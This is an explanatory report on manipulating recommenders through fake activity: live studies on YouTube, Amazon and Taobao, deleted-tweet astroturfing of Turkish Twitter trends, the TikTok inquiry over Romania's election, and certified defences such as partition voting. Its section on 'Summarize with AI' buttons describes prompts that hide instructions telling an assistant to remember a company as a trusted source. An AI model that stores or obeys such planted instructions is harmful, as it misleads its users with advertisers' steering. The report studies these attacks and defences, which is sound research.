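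Amazon showed a list based on views only for products that had sold fewer than about five times in a certain period. Once a product sold better, Amazon replaced that list with items "frequently bought together". Yang and Gong excluded from their results the anchors that lost their view-based lists after the attack had already succeeded. The remaining anchors were products that hardly anyone was buying, so a place beside them may not have been worth much.

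Yelp recommended only restaurants in the same city, three at a time. Some entries in its lists seemed immune to the attack. Yang and Gong suspected that sponsors had paid for those entries, but they also thought Yelp might be taking reviews into account.

On LinkedIn, the "items" were people. The site requires detailed personal information, so the researchers used five real users' accounts instead of creating new ones. Starting from those five users, they collected about 200 people's public profiles and added those people's direct connections.

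In Yang and Gong's simulations, where they could vary one thing at a time, an attacker who couldn't see view counts did worse. The live results can't confirm that hidden view counts were the main reason, because the sites also differed in list length and number of items.

### Changing one person's history

Xing and colleagues used a different weakness to change individual users' recommendations on YouTube, Google and Amazon. When someone visited a web page the attacker controlled, hidden code made their browser send requests to one of these sites, as if they had watched a video, run a search or looked at a product. The site added this activity to their history and adjusted its recommendations. The attack affects only people who visit the page, so the attacker has to reach each victim separately.

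When Xing and colleagues tested YouTube, two of the 20 to 40 suggestions beside a video depended on the viewer's history. For each of 100 popular channels, they polluted a new account's history to promote that channel. They then opened 114 videos with each account, and both personalized suggestions came from the promoted channel every time. Real accounts were harder to influence. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a video from a less popular promoted channel beside all three of the videos they chose to watch.

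On Google, injecting one to three searches raised 44% of the targeted first-page results by at least one place, but the effect lasted for at most ten minutes or four further searches. A longer-lasting attack, which injected 25 searches, raised 17% of targeted results. That figure overstates how often a single set of 25 searches would work, because the researchers tried 25 sets for each page and counted a success if any worked.

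On Amazon, the researchers targeted the 100 best-selling products in each of 32 categories and got about 78% of them onto a new visitor's home page. The rate was only 5% for gift cards, where Amazon tended to recommend its own. Less popular products were harder to promote because Amazon had linked them to few other products. Polluting one person's history relies on links already in the site's data, whereas Yang and Gong's attack creates new ones.

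In one small test, Xing and colleagues also created a link between two YouTube videos themselves, using a few dozen shared views. They uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch them one after the other. The videos had no other audience and received 65 and 68 views. When the researchers added one video to a new account's history, YouTube recommended the other, and put it first beside 80 of the 114 test videos. New accounts without the added history never saw it.

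In a follow-up, *Your online interests-Pwned!* (2014), Meng, Xing and colleagues polluted people's profiles to attract higher-paying advertisements and tested the method on a large advertising service.

### For everyone, or only for one user?

Zhang and colleagues considered an attacker who alters unencrypted web pages on their way to readers, for example on a public wireless network, so that each reader's browser would quietly open a target and an anchor in the background. The researchers imitated these visits with their own software and accounts, without attacking real readers. They did this on YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and 360 App Market, a Chinese store for Android apps.

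Each target had one anchor, and most of the tests lasted a week. In one version, the software made anonymous visits and the researchers checked whether the anchor's list had changed for everybody. In the other, the software was logged in and the researchers checked what the logged-in user saw.

| Site | List changed for everyone | List changed for the logged-in user |
|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market | 41 of 50 (82%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
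| Taobao | 15 of 50 (30%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| YouTube | 7 of 100 (7%) | 68%, averaged over nine users |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 (4%) |

Only the middle column measures the effect of poisoning shared data. On YouTube, an attacker who checked results from the account that made the visits would have overestimated the attack's effect nearly tenfold.

The 7% success rate on YouTube is also far below the rate of over half that Yang and Gong had reported. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YouTube could detect some of the fake visits, but their anchors were also much more popular than Yang and Gong's, with an average of 2.4 million views. The seven successful anchors averaged 75,700. Zhang and colleagues' software also didn't replace anchors that failed, so comparing the two studies can't show whether YouTube's defences had improved.

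In another YouTube test, Zhang and colleagues used nine accounts to like and comment on both the anchor and the target video in 100 pairs, and 15 of the targets then appeared in their anchor's recommendation list for everyone. They call this much more effective than anonymous visits, which had worked for 7 targets, though chance could explain the difference. It's also hard to see how nine likes could matter for anchors that averaged more than two million views. The researchers had matched each target with an anchor that resembled it, so YouTube might have started to recommend some of the targets anyway. They report no results for untouched pairs, which would settle the question.

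Zhang and colleagues also polluted the histories of single accounts to change what appeared on those accounts' home pages. On YouTube, this worked better when they had deleted the account's earlier history. On Taobao, it failed for all 50 targets, apparently because the site used that part of the page for products it was promoting.

### How much of the data was fake?

None of these studies reports what share of the data was poisoned, because outsiders don't know how much activity a platform records. A rough calculation is possible for Yang and Gong's YouTube test, since *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) cites a figure from YouTube that people watched a billion hours of video a day in 2017.

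Yang and Gong don't make clear whether their limit of 2,400 fake co-visitations every 12 hours applied to each target or to all 40 together. If it applied to all 40, the program played about 480 hours of video a day, or 0.00005% of the total. If it applied to each target, the figure was about 19,000 hours, or 0.002%. Viewing time isn't the same as training data, but even the larger share is hundreds of times smaller than one percent.

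Fake visits probably made up a much larger share of the anchors' own views. Yang and Gong plot the number of fake visits an anchor needed on a scale that runs to 1,000. If an anchor with 3,000 genuine views needed 300 fake ones, about 9% of its views would be fake. The attacker only has to compete with the genuine activity around the chosen anchors, so the platform's total size matters less than it seems.

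### The systems have changed

YouTube no longer relies on the system that Yang and Gong assumed. *PLUM* (2025) describes a recommender built on a language model, which YouTube has added to its existing system. The new recommender still learns from what users do, so fake activity could affect it, but the 2017 results don't show how much.

The personalized suggestions that Xing and colleagues manipulated also seem to have changed. They had filled both personalized places in the list of suggestions beside a playing video. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, which didn't test an attack, later found that an account's viewing history had little effect on that list. The results from Xing and colleagues and from Yang and Gong are good evidence that live recommenders once responded to injected activity, but poor evidence of how easily an attacker could manipulate today's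 recommenders.

### Ethics and disclosure

Yang and Gong said they knew of no way to get these results without affecting the real systems. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, and confirmed that their research was exempt from review by the board that oversees studies involving people. They said the risk to users was seeing some items the attack had promoted.

That description leaves out the real restaurants on Yelp and real people on LinkedIn that the researchers tried to demote. They might have lost customers or professional contacts if the attack worked. The paper doesn't mention asking them for permission or removing the fake visits afterwards.

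Zhang and colleagues used a private router and their own accounts for the attacks on personal histories. They refused to post fake reviews on Yelp because these could mislead people, although they did leave comments such as "I like it" on YouTube. Their anonymous visits still changed lists for other people on three of the four sites. Xing and colleagues recruited volunteers for their tests on real accounts, but their paper has no ethics statement. Neither group mentions telling the companies about the attacks, and none of the three papers reports a reply from a company or a change made in response.

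No later group appears to have published a test that poisoned a live platform's shared data. In *Reverse Attack* (2021), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues collected recommendations from live sites to learn how items were related. For ethical reasons, they attacked only recommenders trained on existing datasets. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker works in rounds and learns from the recommendations shown to its own fake accounts, as a live attacker could. But the researchers measure success offline, on genuine users whose data they have set aside.

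## Who has manipulated commercial recommenders outside research?

Sellers, advertisers and political campaigners all have reasons to try what Yang and Gong did on YouTube. Fake clicks, likes and accounts are common, but their existence doesn't prove that anybody has manipulated a recommender. That takes evidence for three separate claims:

1. Somebody produced fake activity on the platform.
2. The recommender counted that activity instead of filtering it out.
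3. The recommender then showed people something different.

Fake accounts often leave traces that outsiders can find, but usually only the platform knows which clicks its recommender counts. Showing that the accounts changed recommendations also requires a record of those recommendations and good reason to think they would have been different without the accounts.

### Fake clicks on Taobao

In *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe a fraud they call the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack. Fake clicks connect a low-quality product with popular ones, so that the recommender offers it to people interested in the popular ones. This works on the same principle as Yang and Gong's fake co-visitations, but here the aim is to sell the product.

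Li and colleagues presented this as a new kind of attack. Two years later, *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) called it a common fraud on Taobao and described organised groups of crowd workers who do the clicking together to save time and money. Two of the team worked at Alibaba, which owns Taobao.

Working together also makes the groups easier to find. The 2021 detector, RICD, treats the click records as a network that links each customer to the products they clicked on. It then looks for near-bicliques, which are groups of customers and products with only a few of the possible links missing. Many genuine shoppers click on the same three best-sellers, but their other clicks differ. If thirty accounts click on those best-sellers and also on the same obscure phone case, they are probably working together.

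Li and colleagues report that their method found large-scale fake clicking quickly and effectively in real shopping data. Yu and colleagues considered it the best existing method for detecting this attack, but noted that it ignores other information about customers and products, such as numbers of purchases, and requires manual adjustment.

Their own detector first finds the customers and products in the network's (α, β)-core. This is the largest part of the network in which every customer has clicked on at least α of the products and every product has clicks from at least β of the customers. Suppose three fraudsters all click on the same four products. They belong to the core with α = 4 and β = 3, while a shopper who has clicked on only two products does not. The detector repeats this for many values of α and β, adds the information that RICD ignores, and sorts the customers into communities.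 A neural network then learns from a partly labelled set of examples to classify each click as genuine or fake.

Yu and colleagues report that for this attack their detector's F1 score was at least 13.83% better than those of existing methods. F1 combines precision, the fraction of flagged clicks that really are fake, with recall, the fraction of fake clicks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

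A detector with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of about 0.62. The score compares detectors on already labelled clicks, so it doesn't measure what share of all clicks on Taobao are fake.

The evidence of fake clicks on Taobao is good, since some of it comes from people with access to the platform's data. It's also plausible that the recommender counts some of these clicks. *Billion-scale Commodity Embedding for E-commerce Recommendation in Alibaba* (2018) describes how a team working on Taobao built a network of related items from the past behaviour of one billion users and used it for recommendations in the mobile app. Any fake clicks that got through the platform's filters could have created false links in that network.

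The evidence that the fraud changes what shoppers see is indirect. Both groups of researchers say the attack has this effect, but they set out to detect fake clicks, not to measure changes in recommendations. The best evidence is the test by Zhang and colleagues, in which 15 of 50 Taobao lists changed after automated visits. The fraud's popularity is weaker evidence, because a seller whose sales rise after a campaign can't easily tell whether the recommender caused the increase.

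### Fake trends on Twitter

The evidence is much stronger for Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey. This list is simpler than the recommenders described so far because it ranks words and hashtags by recent activity, without learning users' tastes. Manipulating it is therefore not data poisoning in the strict sense, but fake activity can push an item up the list in much the same way. The list is also public, so outsiders can record what Twitter showed.

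For *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues first signed up a new account, as bait, for a scheme that promised free followers and that they suspected of stealing passwords. Over six months, somebody used the account to post 563 tweets promoting keywords that were about to trend, and quickly deleted them.

In these attacks, many accounts controlled by one person posted the same keyword at almost the same time, usually with a string of random dictionary words. One such string translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The attackers typically deleted the tweets within ten minutes, but Twitter's trending software still counted them. The deletions hid the attack from the public and from the owners of hijacked accounts.

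To find more cases, Elmas and colleagues combined a record of Turkish trends with a 1% sample of all tweets, which included notices of deletions. They labelled several thousand trends by hand and developed a rule for identifying attacks. A trend counted as attacked if the sample contained at least four deleted tweets made of random words and the attackers had deleted more than 45% of all random-word tweets. In their tests, the rule found 98.9% of the attacked trends and flagged no ordinary ones.

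Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule identified 32,895 attacked trends and 108,682 accounts that had taken part. The number of different keywords was smaller, at 19,485, because a keyword that trended on two days counted twice. Attacked trends made up 6.6% of Turkey's top 50 over this period, but a much larger share of the places near the top. For the summer of 2019, when the researchers recorded the lists every five minutes, the average daily shares were:

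| List | Turkey | World |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 47.5% | 13.7% |
| Top 10 | 26.7% | 19.7% |

The world figures also come from Turkish attacks, some large enough to reach the global list. The researchers looked for the same pattern in other countries but could not confirm any cases.

The summer of 2019 may not have been typical, because it included a rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election. Four days before the vote, the attacked share of Turkey's top five reached 68.4%. However, the true shares were probably higher than the measured ones, because a 1% sample misses small attacks.

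An attacked keyword might have trended anyway, so Elmas and colleagues examined the tweets posted before each keyword reached the list. In 71% of 1,650 cases, the attackers had already deleted all their tweets by then. In 90.6%, at least half of the earlier tweets in the sample that contained the keyword were deleted the same day. The researchers conclude that the attacks created these trends from scratch. "At least half" is a rather loose standard for that conclusion, since genuine interest could account for the other tweets, but the timing supports it. Attacked keywords typically reached the list about five minutes after the tweets that contained them, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. They also stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other top-ten trends.

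The researchers estimate that 94.8% of attacks succeeded, because they found only 1,085 attacked hashtags that failed to trend that day or the next. The estimated success rate is probably too high, because the detection rule requires four tweets in a 1% sample, which correspond to about 400 tweets on the platform. It would therefore miss many small attacks, which were also the most likely to fail.

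Most of the customers appear to have been advertisers and interest groups rather than governments. Of the 6,566 keywords that attackers promoted in 2019, 2,131 were illicit advertisements, mainly for betting sites, and 1,219 were appeals for government action, such as jobs for food engineers. Another 802 were political. One network of accounts promoted 80 trends for Turkey's main opposition party and 80 for the ruling party, which suggests its operators were selling a service.

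Many of the accounts belonged to real people. In a sample of 1,031 that were still active, nearly half had posted original tweets and held conversations that seemed human. The researchers contacted 13 of the owners and confirmed that someone else partly controlled their accounts. Some owners knew but didn't think it was a serious problem, because the tweets disappeared so quickly.

The study shows that fake activity changed what Twitter displayed, but it does not show how many people noticed or changed their minds. Some trends did attract attention. In September 2018, attackers promoted a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out", and the news media then discussed it widely. Several academic papers treated the hashtag as a spontaneous expression of public feeling, because the tweets that had started it were gone.

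Elmas and colleagues reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019, and the company acknowledged that they existed. When the researchers wrote again in June 2020, Twitter replied that it would pass the information to the relevant team. The attacks were still going on in February 2021.

Twitter may have filtered some of the fake activity out of its published tweet counts but not out of the process that selected trends. Attacked trends had more surviving tweets in the sample than other trends did, yet their published tweet counts were lower, with a median of 18,000 against 27,000. The researchers suggest that Twitter left out suspicious accounts when it counted the tweets.

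### TikTok and the Romanian election

The European Commission's case against TikTok concerns a potentially much larger effect, but there is less public evidence for it. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in December, and on the 17th the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

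The European Commission announced in *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) that it would investigate the risk to TikTok's recommender from "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation of the service" and TikTok's policies on political advertisements and paid political content. The Commission said it had taken account of declassified Romanian intelligence reports, reports from third parties and TikTok's own documents. It stressed that opening the case did not prejudge the outcome.

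The Commission suspects that TikTok broke the law by failing to assess and reduce risks to elections. It could rule against TikTok without establishing that fake accounts had changed anybody's feed, and a campaign could have changed people's feeds even if TikTok had done everything the law requires.

The law sets no deadline, and the investigation was still open in the autumn of 2026. In January, the Commission told members of the European Parliament that it was still collecting facts and reviewing evidence (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026). On 8 October, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Romanian journalists that it was asking TikTok for a considerable amount of evidence, that other European elections were now contributing to the case, and that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover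 (Dima, *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă în ancheta Comisiei Europene*, 2026).

Some of the best public evidence of fake activity comes from TikTok. Romania Insider reports that the company described a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that tried to promote Georgescu and the political party AUR by posting large numbers of comments. The article dates this to December 2024. If that is when the accounts were active, rather than when TikTok removed them, the campaign came too late to affect the first round.

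It is unclear whether the recommender counted this network's activity. In a separate case about the effects of TikTok's feed on mental health, the Commission said the recommender relies on engagement signals such as views and likes. Fake views and likes could therefore influence it if they get past TikTok's filters. But the reported network posted comments, and TikTok described its campaign only as an attempt.

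Public evidence that fake accounts changed the feed is even weaker. The Commission has called this a suspicion to investigate, and the claim that bots amplified disinformation comes from documents the Romanian authorities sent to it. Some news reports do not clearly separate such claims from established facts. Dumitrescu, in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*, wrote that the documents "showed" that massive campaigns had taken place, while Dima attributed the claim about bots to the Romanian authorities. In November 2026, Lefterescu, in *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE*, still referred to accusations of possible manipulation.

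If TikTok did show Georgescu's videos to unusually many people, the cause could have been fake accounts, genuine supporters watching and sharing the videos, or paid promotion. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need TikTok's internal records of which activity the recommender counted and where it sent the videos. The Commission can request access to the algorithms, and in December 2024 it ordered TikTok to preserve data about election risks.

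TikTok gave an account of the election in a report of 2 April 2025, published under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. According to Income Magazine's *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, the company described the threats it had seen and its contacts with the authorities, and said it had removed six covert influence networks in 2024. The removals show that TikTok detected these networks, but not whether its recommender had already counted their activity. The company has also told the Commission about changes for later elections, including better detection and labelling of political accounts.

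This case is separate from the one about mental health. On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed can draw people into "rabbit holes", an endless supply of similar and potentially harmful videos. Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026) lists earlier preliminary findings in the mental health case on addictive design and the protection of children. None of these findings concerns fake activity. Cybernews reports in *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* that TikTok called the Commission's November statements "fundamentally inaccurate", but TikTok was not replying to the allegations about the election.

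### Instructions to remember a company

AI assistants also recommend products and sources, and companies have started trying to influence those recommendations. In *That helpful "Summarize with AI" button?* (February 2026), Microsoft's security researchers describe a practice they call "AI recommendation poisoning". Some companies put buttons on their websites that offer to have an assistant summarise the page. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

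The researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One company sold security products, and all were real businesses rather than criminal groups. Some were only requests to treat the company's website as an authority, while the most aggressive contained complete marketing copy. Free software for adding such buttons to a website made the practice easy to adopt.

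Many assistants can save notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and consult them in later conversations. The hidden request tries to add one of these notes. Despite the attack's name, this is not data poisoning, because it doesn't change the training data or the model's weights. The note affects only the person who clicked, who can delete it without anybody retraining the model. The closest parallel among the experiments on live platforms is the work of Xing and colleagues, who changed one person's recommendations by adding fake entries to that person's history.

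The links Microsoft reported show that companies tried to influence assistants. In a demonstration with a fictional website, Microsoft's researchers clicked such a button and then found the site listed in the assistant's memory as a trusted source, so at least one assistant could store the instruction. They did not report a measured change in the recommendations that real users received.

In a hypothetical example in the report, a finance chief's company signs a contract worth millions because of a planted note. Microsoft follows the example with "This isn't a thought experiment" and refers to the real attempts. The researchers acknowledge that success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft had added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and in several cases could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

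A stored note could well affect an assistant's later answers, since that is what the memory is for. But the assistant might ignore the note when it compares products, or might have recommended the company anyway. Researchers could measure the effect by asking the same questions with and without the note and counting how often the company appears in the answers.

Summaries of the report have overstated its evidence. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, gives the number of companies as more than 50, which is apparently the number of requests. It also classifies the harm as having already happened, on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked actual attempts.

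## What defences work, and what do they cost?

A defence can fail by missing the poisons or by discarding so much good data that the model gets worse. Many published tests measure both, but far fewer include an attacker who knows the defence and designs the poisons to evade it. Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that stronger attacks have already broken earlier methods of cleaning training data.

### Filtering by neighbours

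A poison made by feature collision has the features of a frog and the label of a ship. A nearest-neighbour filter detects this mismatch by finding, for every training photograph, the others with the closest features. It removes the photograph if most of these neighbours have a different label. If there are five poisons and 50 clean frogs, most of each poison's neighbours are labelled "frog", so the filter removes it.

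The filter gets weaker as the attacker adds poisons, because poisons aimed at the same target lie close to one another and share the label "ship". De Gaspari and colleagues tested a strong version of the attack, which poisoned 70 photographs (14%) in a fine-tuning set of 500. The clean set had only 50 photographs of each class, so a poison could have more poisons than frogs among its neighbours. The victim retrained only the final layer. The researchers counted only attacks that had worked without a defence, so the baseline for each success rate below is 100%.

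| Filter | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 8% | 66% | 48% | 87–89% |
| Spectral signatures | 3% | 55% | 66% | 65–85% |
| EPIC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70–74% |
| Characteristic vectors | 3% | 4% | 4% | 90% |

Networks trained only on clean data had a test accuracy of about 90%. The rates are averages over four networks, except for EPIC, which the researchers tested here only on ResNet-18. On the two ResNets, the nearest-neighbour filter barely affected the bullseye polytope attack, which still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

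Spectral signatures, a defence designed against backdoor attacks, finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the photographs that stand out along it. In this test, it also removed so many clean photographs that accuracy fell to about 65% under the two stronger attacks.

EPIC compares the photographs' gradients during training and drops any photograph whose gradient is unlike any other. It stopped every attack, but accuracy fell by at least 15 percentage points, and at its most aggressive setting the network was 16% to 33% accurate. EPIC's developers had reported better results. De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the difference to the original test's use of the whole CIFAR-10 training set for fine-tuning. Dropping photographs does less harm to a training set of 50,000 than to one of 500.

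De Gaspari and colleagues developed the filter in the last row. For each photograph, it records the mean and variance of the values the network computes at several depths. It computes the same statistics for each class as a whole, poisons included, and removes any photograph that is closer to another class than to its own. The filter relies on the idea that a poison may resemble ships in the last layer but must resemble a frog somewhere in the network to work. When the researchers plotted 200 poisons from each attack, most of those that looked like ordinary ships had failed to poison the network.

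This filter also worked when the network had first trained on a different collection of photographs. The attacks then succeeded at most 4% of the time, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. But every test used ships as poisons and frogs as targets. The method also needs an already trained network, so it doesn't yet work for training from scratch. The attackers knew the victim's data, features and training procedure, but they used standard attacks that took no account of the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to keep the poison's statistics close to those of a ship. De Gaspari and colleagues argue that an effective poison can't do this, but they didn't test such an attack.

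### Making training less sensitive to poisons

Developers can also keep all the data and change how the network learns from it. De Gaspari and colleagues list several such methods but compare only filters, so their results don't show how much these methods reduce the success rate of poisoning attacks.

Strong augmentation changes training photographs much more than the usual shifts and flips. One version blends two photographs and their labels. A blend of 60% poisoned ship and 40% truck keeps the attacker's pixel changes at only 60% of their strength, and its gradient differs from the one the attacker planned. Random noise can similarly disrupt an attack. Noise that typically changes each colour value by 16 can hide a pattern that changes it by at most 8, but it also hides fine detail in clean photographs.

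Another approach limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. This reduces the outsized influence of poisoned examples that the network badly misclassifies. But unusual clean photographs also have large gradients early in training, so the network may learn them less well.

A developer can defend a network by training it against simulated poisons. The software picks some photographs as pretend targets, makes poisons against them, and trains the network to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons. De Gaspari and colleagues report that one such method prevents poisoning effectively but makes the network less accurate on new photographs.

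Attackers can adapt to at least the mildest of these changes. For example, gradient matching worked despite ordinary shifts and flips once Geiping and colleagues also applied them while making the poisons. A defence's success rate against unprepared attackers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works once attackers adapt.

A developer can also try to repair the network after training. Lukas and Kerschbaum retrain it on a small set of trusted photographs while pushing its features as far as possible from those of a frozen copy. This retraining keeps the network accurate on the trusted photographs but doesn't preserve behaviour that those photographs don't use, such as a backdoor. With 500 trusted photographs, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the method repaired every backdoored network they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. On ImageNet, it needed more than 25,000 photographs,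 or 2.5% of the training set.

They argue that adding more poisons can make a backdoor harder to remove but also makes it easier to detect. They tested the repair on backdoors, so it isn't clear whether it would also correct one misclassified frog. The trusted photographs might not include any similar enough to the frog to change its label back.

### Extra protection for vulnerable inputs

If some inputs are much easier to attack than others, a developer can focus on defending those. Xu and colleagues recommend protecting the most vulnerable inputs with manual inspection, checks for disagreement between several models, or certified defences, but they tested none of these.

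Their main measure of vulnerability, EPA, requires the input's true label, which a developer often won't have. They therefore offer a substitute, which is how often clean networks give the input its most frequent label, correct or not. But among 200 random photographs of planes, the substitute's correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.095, even weaker than EPA's. Attackers can also get many high-EPA inputs misclassified, so protecting only the inputs that look vulnerable would leave those exposed.

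Another weakness of checking for disagreement is that the models need to learn from different data. More than half of the attacks by Xu and colleagues worked on all eight networks trained on the same poisoned data, so those networks would have agreed on the wrong label.

### Voting among separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this idea to produce a certificate, a proof that an output can't change unless the attacker poisons more than a stated number of training examples. The method divides the training data into slices that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote.

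Suppose developers divide the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 into 250 slices of about 200 and train one model on each. For one photograph of a frog, 151 models vote "frog", 60 vote "ship", and 39 vote for other labels. Each poisoned photograph added to the data goes into only one slice, so it can change only one vote. At worst, it changes a "frog" vote to "ship", which reduces the lead of 91 by two. After 45 such changes, "frog" still leads by 106 to 105, but one more could reverse the result.

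In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the certificate covers

(n₁ − n₂) / 2 added poisons, rounded down.

Poisoning can reduce an even lead to a tie, which a fixed rule then settles. If that rule favours the runner-up, the certificate covers one fewer poisoned example.

The proof depends on two conditions. The software assigns each photograph to a slice using only the photograph and its label, so adding one doesn't move any others. Training must also be deterministic, so the same slice always produces the same model. A model trained on a slice without poisons then votes exactly as it would have without the attack. The same reasoning applies to removing poisons, so a developer who has only the possibly poisoned data can conclude that removing up to 45 poisons wouldn't change the answer.

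This certificate covers 45 poisons in 50,000, or 0.09%. It covers only 22 altered photographs, because changing an existing photograph amounts to removing one and adding another. The new version may go into a different slice, so each alteration can change two votes. This matters because most research on targeted poisoning alters photographs already in the training set. Xu and colleagues say such attacks are notably easier than those that can only add photographs.

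On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images, or about 0.8% of the 60,000 in the training set. On CIFAR-10, they certified at least half against only nine added images, or 0.018% of the training set, while many attacks alter 500.

These numbers are guaranteed to hold against every possible attack, including attacks by people who fully understand the defence. Voting may stop many real attacks that use more poisons, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this. It also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, since the models may vote for the wrong label even without an attack.

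The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each of the 250 models is trained on only about 20 photographs per class. The developer also has to run all 250 to classify one picture. Using more slices means the attacker has to change more votes, but it leaves each model with less training data. Levine and Feizi also propose a version in which every model is trained on all the photographs but only its own slice of the labels. It protects against attackers who change labels, so it wouldn't help against clean-label poisons.

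### What theory says about any learning method

A better method might tolerate much more poison than these certificates cover. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied how far any method could go. In their setting, the attacker knows the target and can replace a share η of the training examples with anything at all, while the learner doesn't know which input is the target. They also assume that some model in the class under consideration classifies all the clean data correctly. The lowest error that any learning method can guarantee then grows in proportion to

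η × d,

where "error" means the probability that the attacker can get a randomly drawn target misclassified, and d measures the complexity of the class of models. This measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three points in a plane into any two groups, provided the points aren't in a row, but they can't do this for any set of four. Their VC dimension is therefore 3, and with 1% of the data poisoned, the unavoidable error is roughly 3%, multiplied by a constant.

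The product η × d grows quickly for models with many features. A linear classifier with 2,048 features has a VC dimension of 2,049, so in the dog-and-fish experiment, which had one poison among 1,801 photographs, η × d is about 1.1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theory provides no guarantee here. That is consistent with the attack's perfect success rate but doesn't explain it, because the result concerns the worst possible data and an attacker who doesn't need clean labels. Real photographs may be much easier to protect.

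The assumption that some model makes no mistakes is also unrealistic for most photographs. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies the problem without that assumption.

The lethal dose conjecture says that a defence can tolerate at most about N/n poisoned examples, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learning method needs to classify a given input accurately. The conjecture has not been proved in general. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* shows that if the conjecture is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model uses that most efficient method.

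Suppose n is 100 and N is 50,000, so the limit is about 500 poisoned examples. A developer who splits the data into slices of 200 examples and trains a model on each has 250 models. If 225 give the correct label and 25 all give the same wrong one, the certificate covers about 100 poisoned examples. That is a fifth of the limit, so better voting could raise that number at most about fivefold.

The two approaches broadly agree, because more complex classes of models generally need more examples to learn from. They also suggest that certificates would improve if models could learn from fewer examples. If each model needed 10 examples instead of 100, the limit would rise from 500 poisons to 5,000. This would also explain why certificates are so much stronger for handwritten digits, which take fewer examples to learn than frogs and ships. Starting from an already trained network might reduce the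 number of examples needed, but then the developer has to trust that network's training data.

### Fake users and detection errors

Detectors of fake users, like filters for photographs, can be evaded by an attacker who knows which patterns they use to tell fake ratings from real ones. The classifier that Fang and colleagues used worked well after training on examples of the same attack, but another detector did no better than guessing against AlignPoison.

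Detection mistakes also harm genuine users. Suppose a site has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector catches 80% of the fake ones but wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It will flag 800 fake accounts and 9,990 real ones, so more than 90% of the flagged accounts are real. Ignoring these users' ratings makes their recommendations worse, and closing their accounts harms them much more.

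Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, compared several defences for a matrix-factorisation recommender. This table gives results for Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited. The attack columns show the hit ratio for lists of 50 recommendations, and recall is the fraction of a person's held-out visits that the recommender put in their top 20.

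| Defence | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev | Recall without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148% | 0.120% | 0.201% | 0.246% | 11.35% |
| Removing noisy data | 0.200% | 0.165% | 0.292% | 0.355% | 10.48% |
| Fake-user detection (GraphRfi) | 0.159% | 0.154% | 0.174% | 0.206% | 10.43% |
| Robust training (APR) | 0.201% | 0.184% | 0.034% | 0.261% | 13.06% |
| Robust training (PamaCF) | 0.070% | 0.064% | 0.021% | 0.079% | 13.48% |

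DP and Rev use optimisation to choose the fake ratings. The targets were unpopular items that appeared on nobody's list before the attack.

Detection made little difference to any of the attacks, and the changes are small enough to be due to chance. It also reduced recall, which the researchers attribute to mistaking genuine users for fake ones. But a related measure that gives more weight to the top of the list rose from 7.16% to 7.97%, so it isn't clear that the recommendations got worse overall. Removing noisy data raised the attackers' hit ratios in all four cases. A detector that used a language model did better on a dataset of news articles, cutting the bandwagon attack's hit ratio from 0.169% to 0.083% without reducing recall.

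### Training that tolerates fake users

The two robust training methods in the table add a second term to the recommender's loss:

L(Θ) + λL(Θ + Δ)

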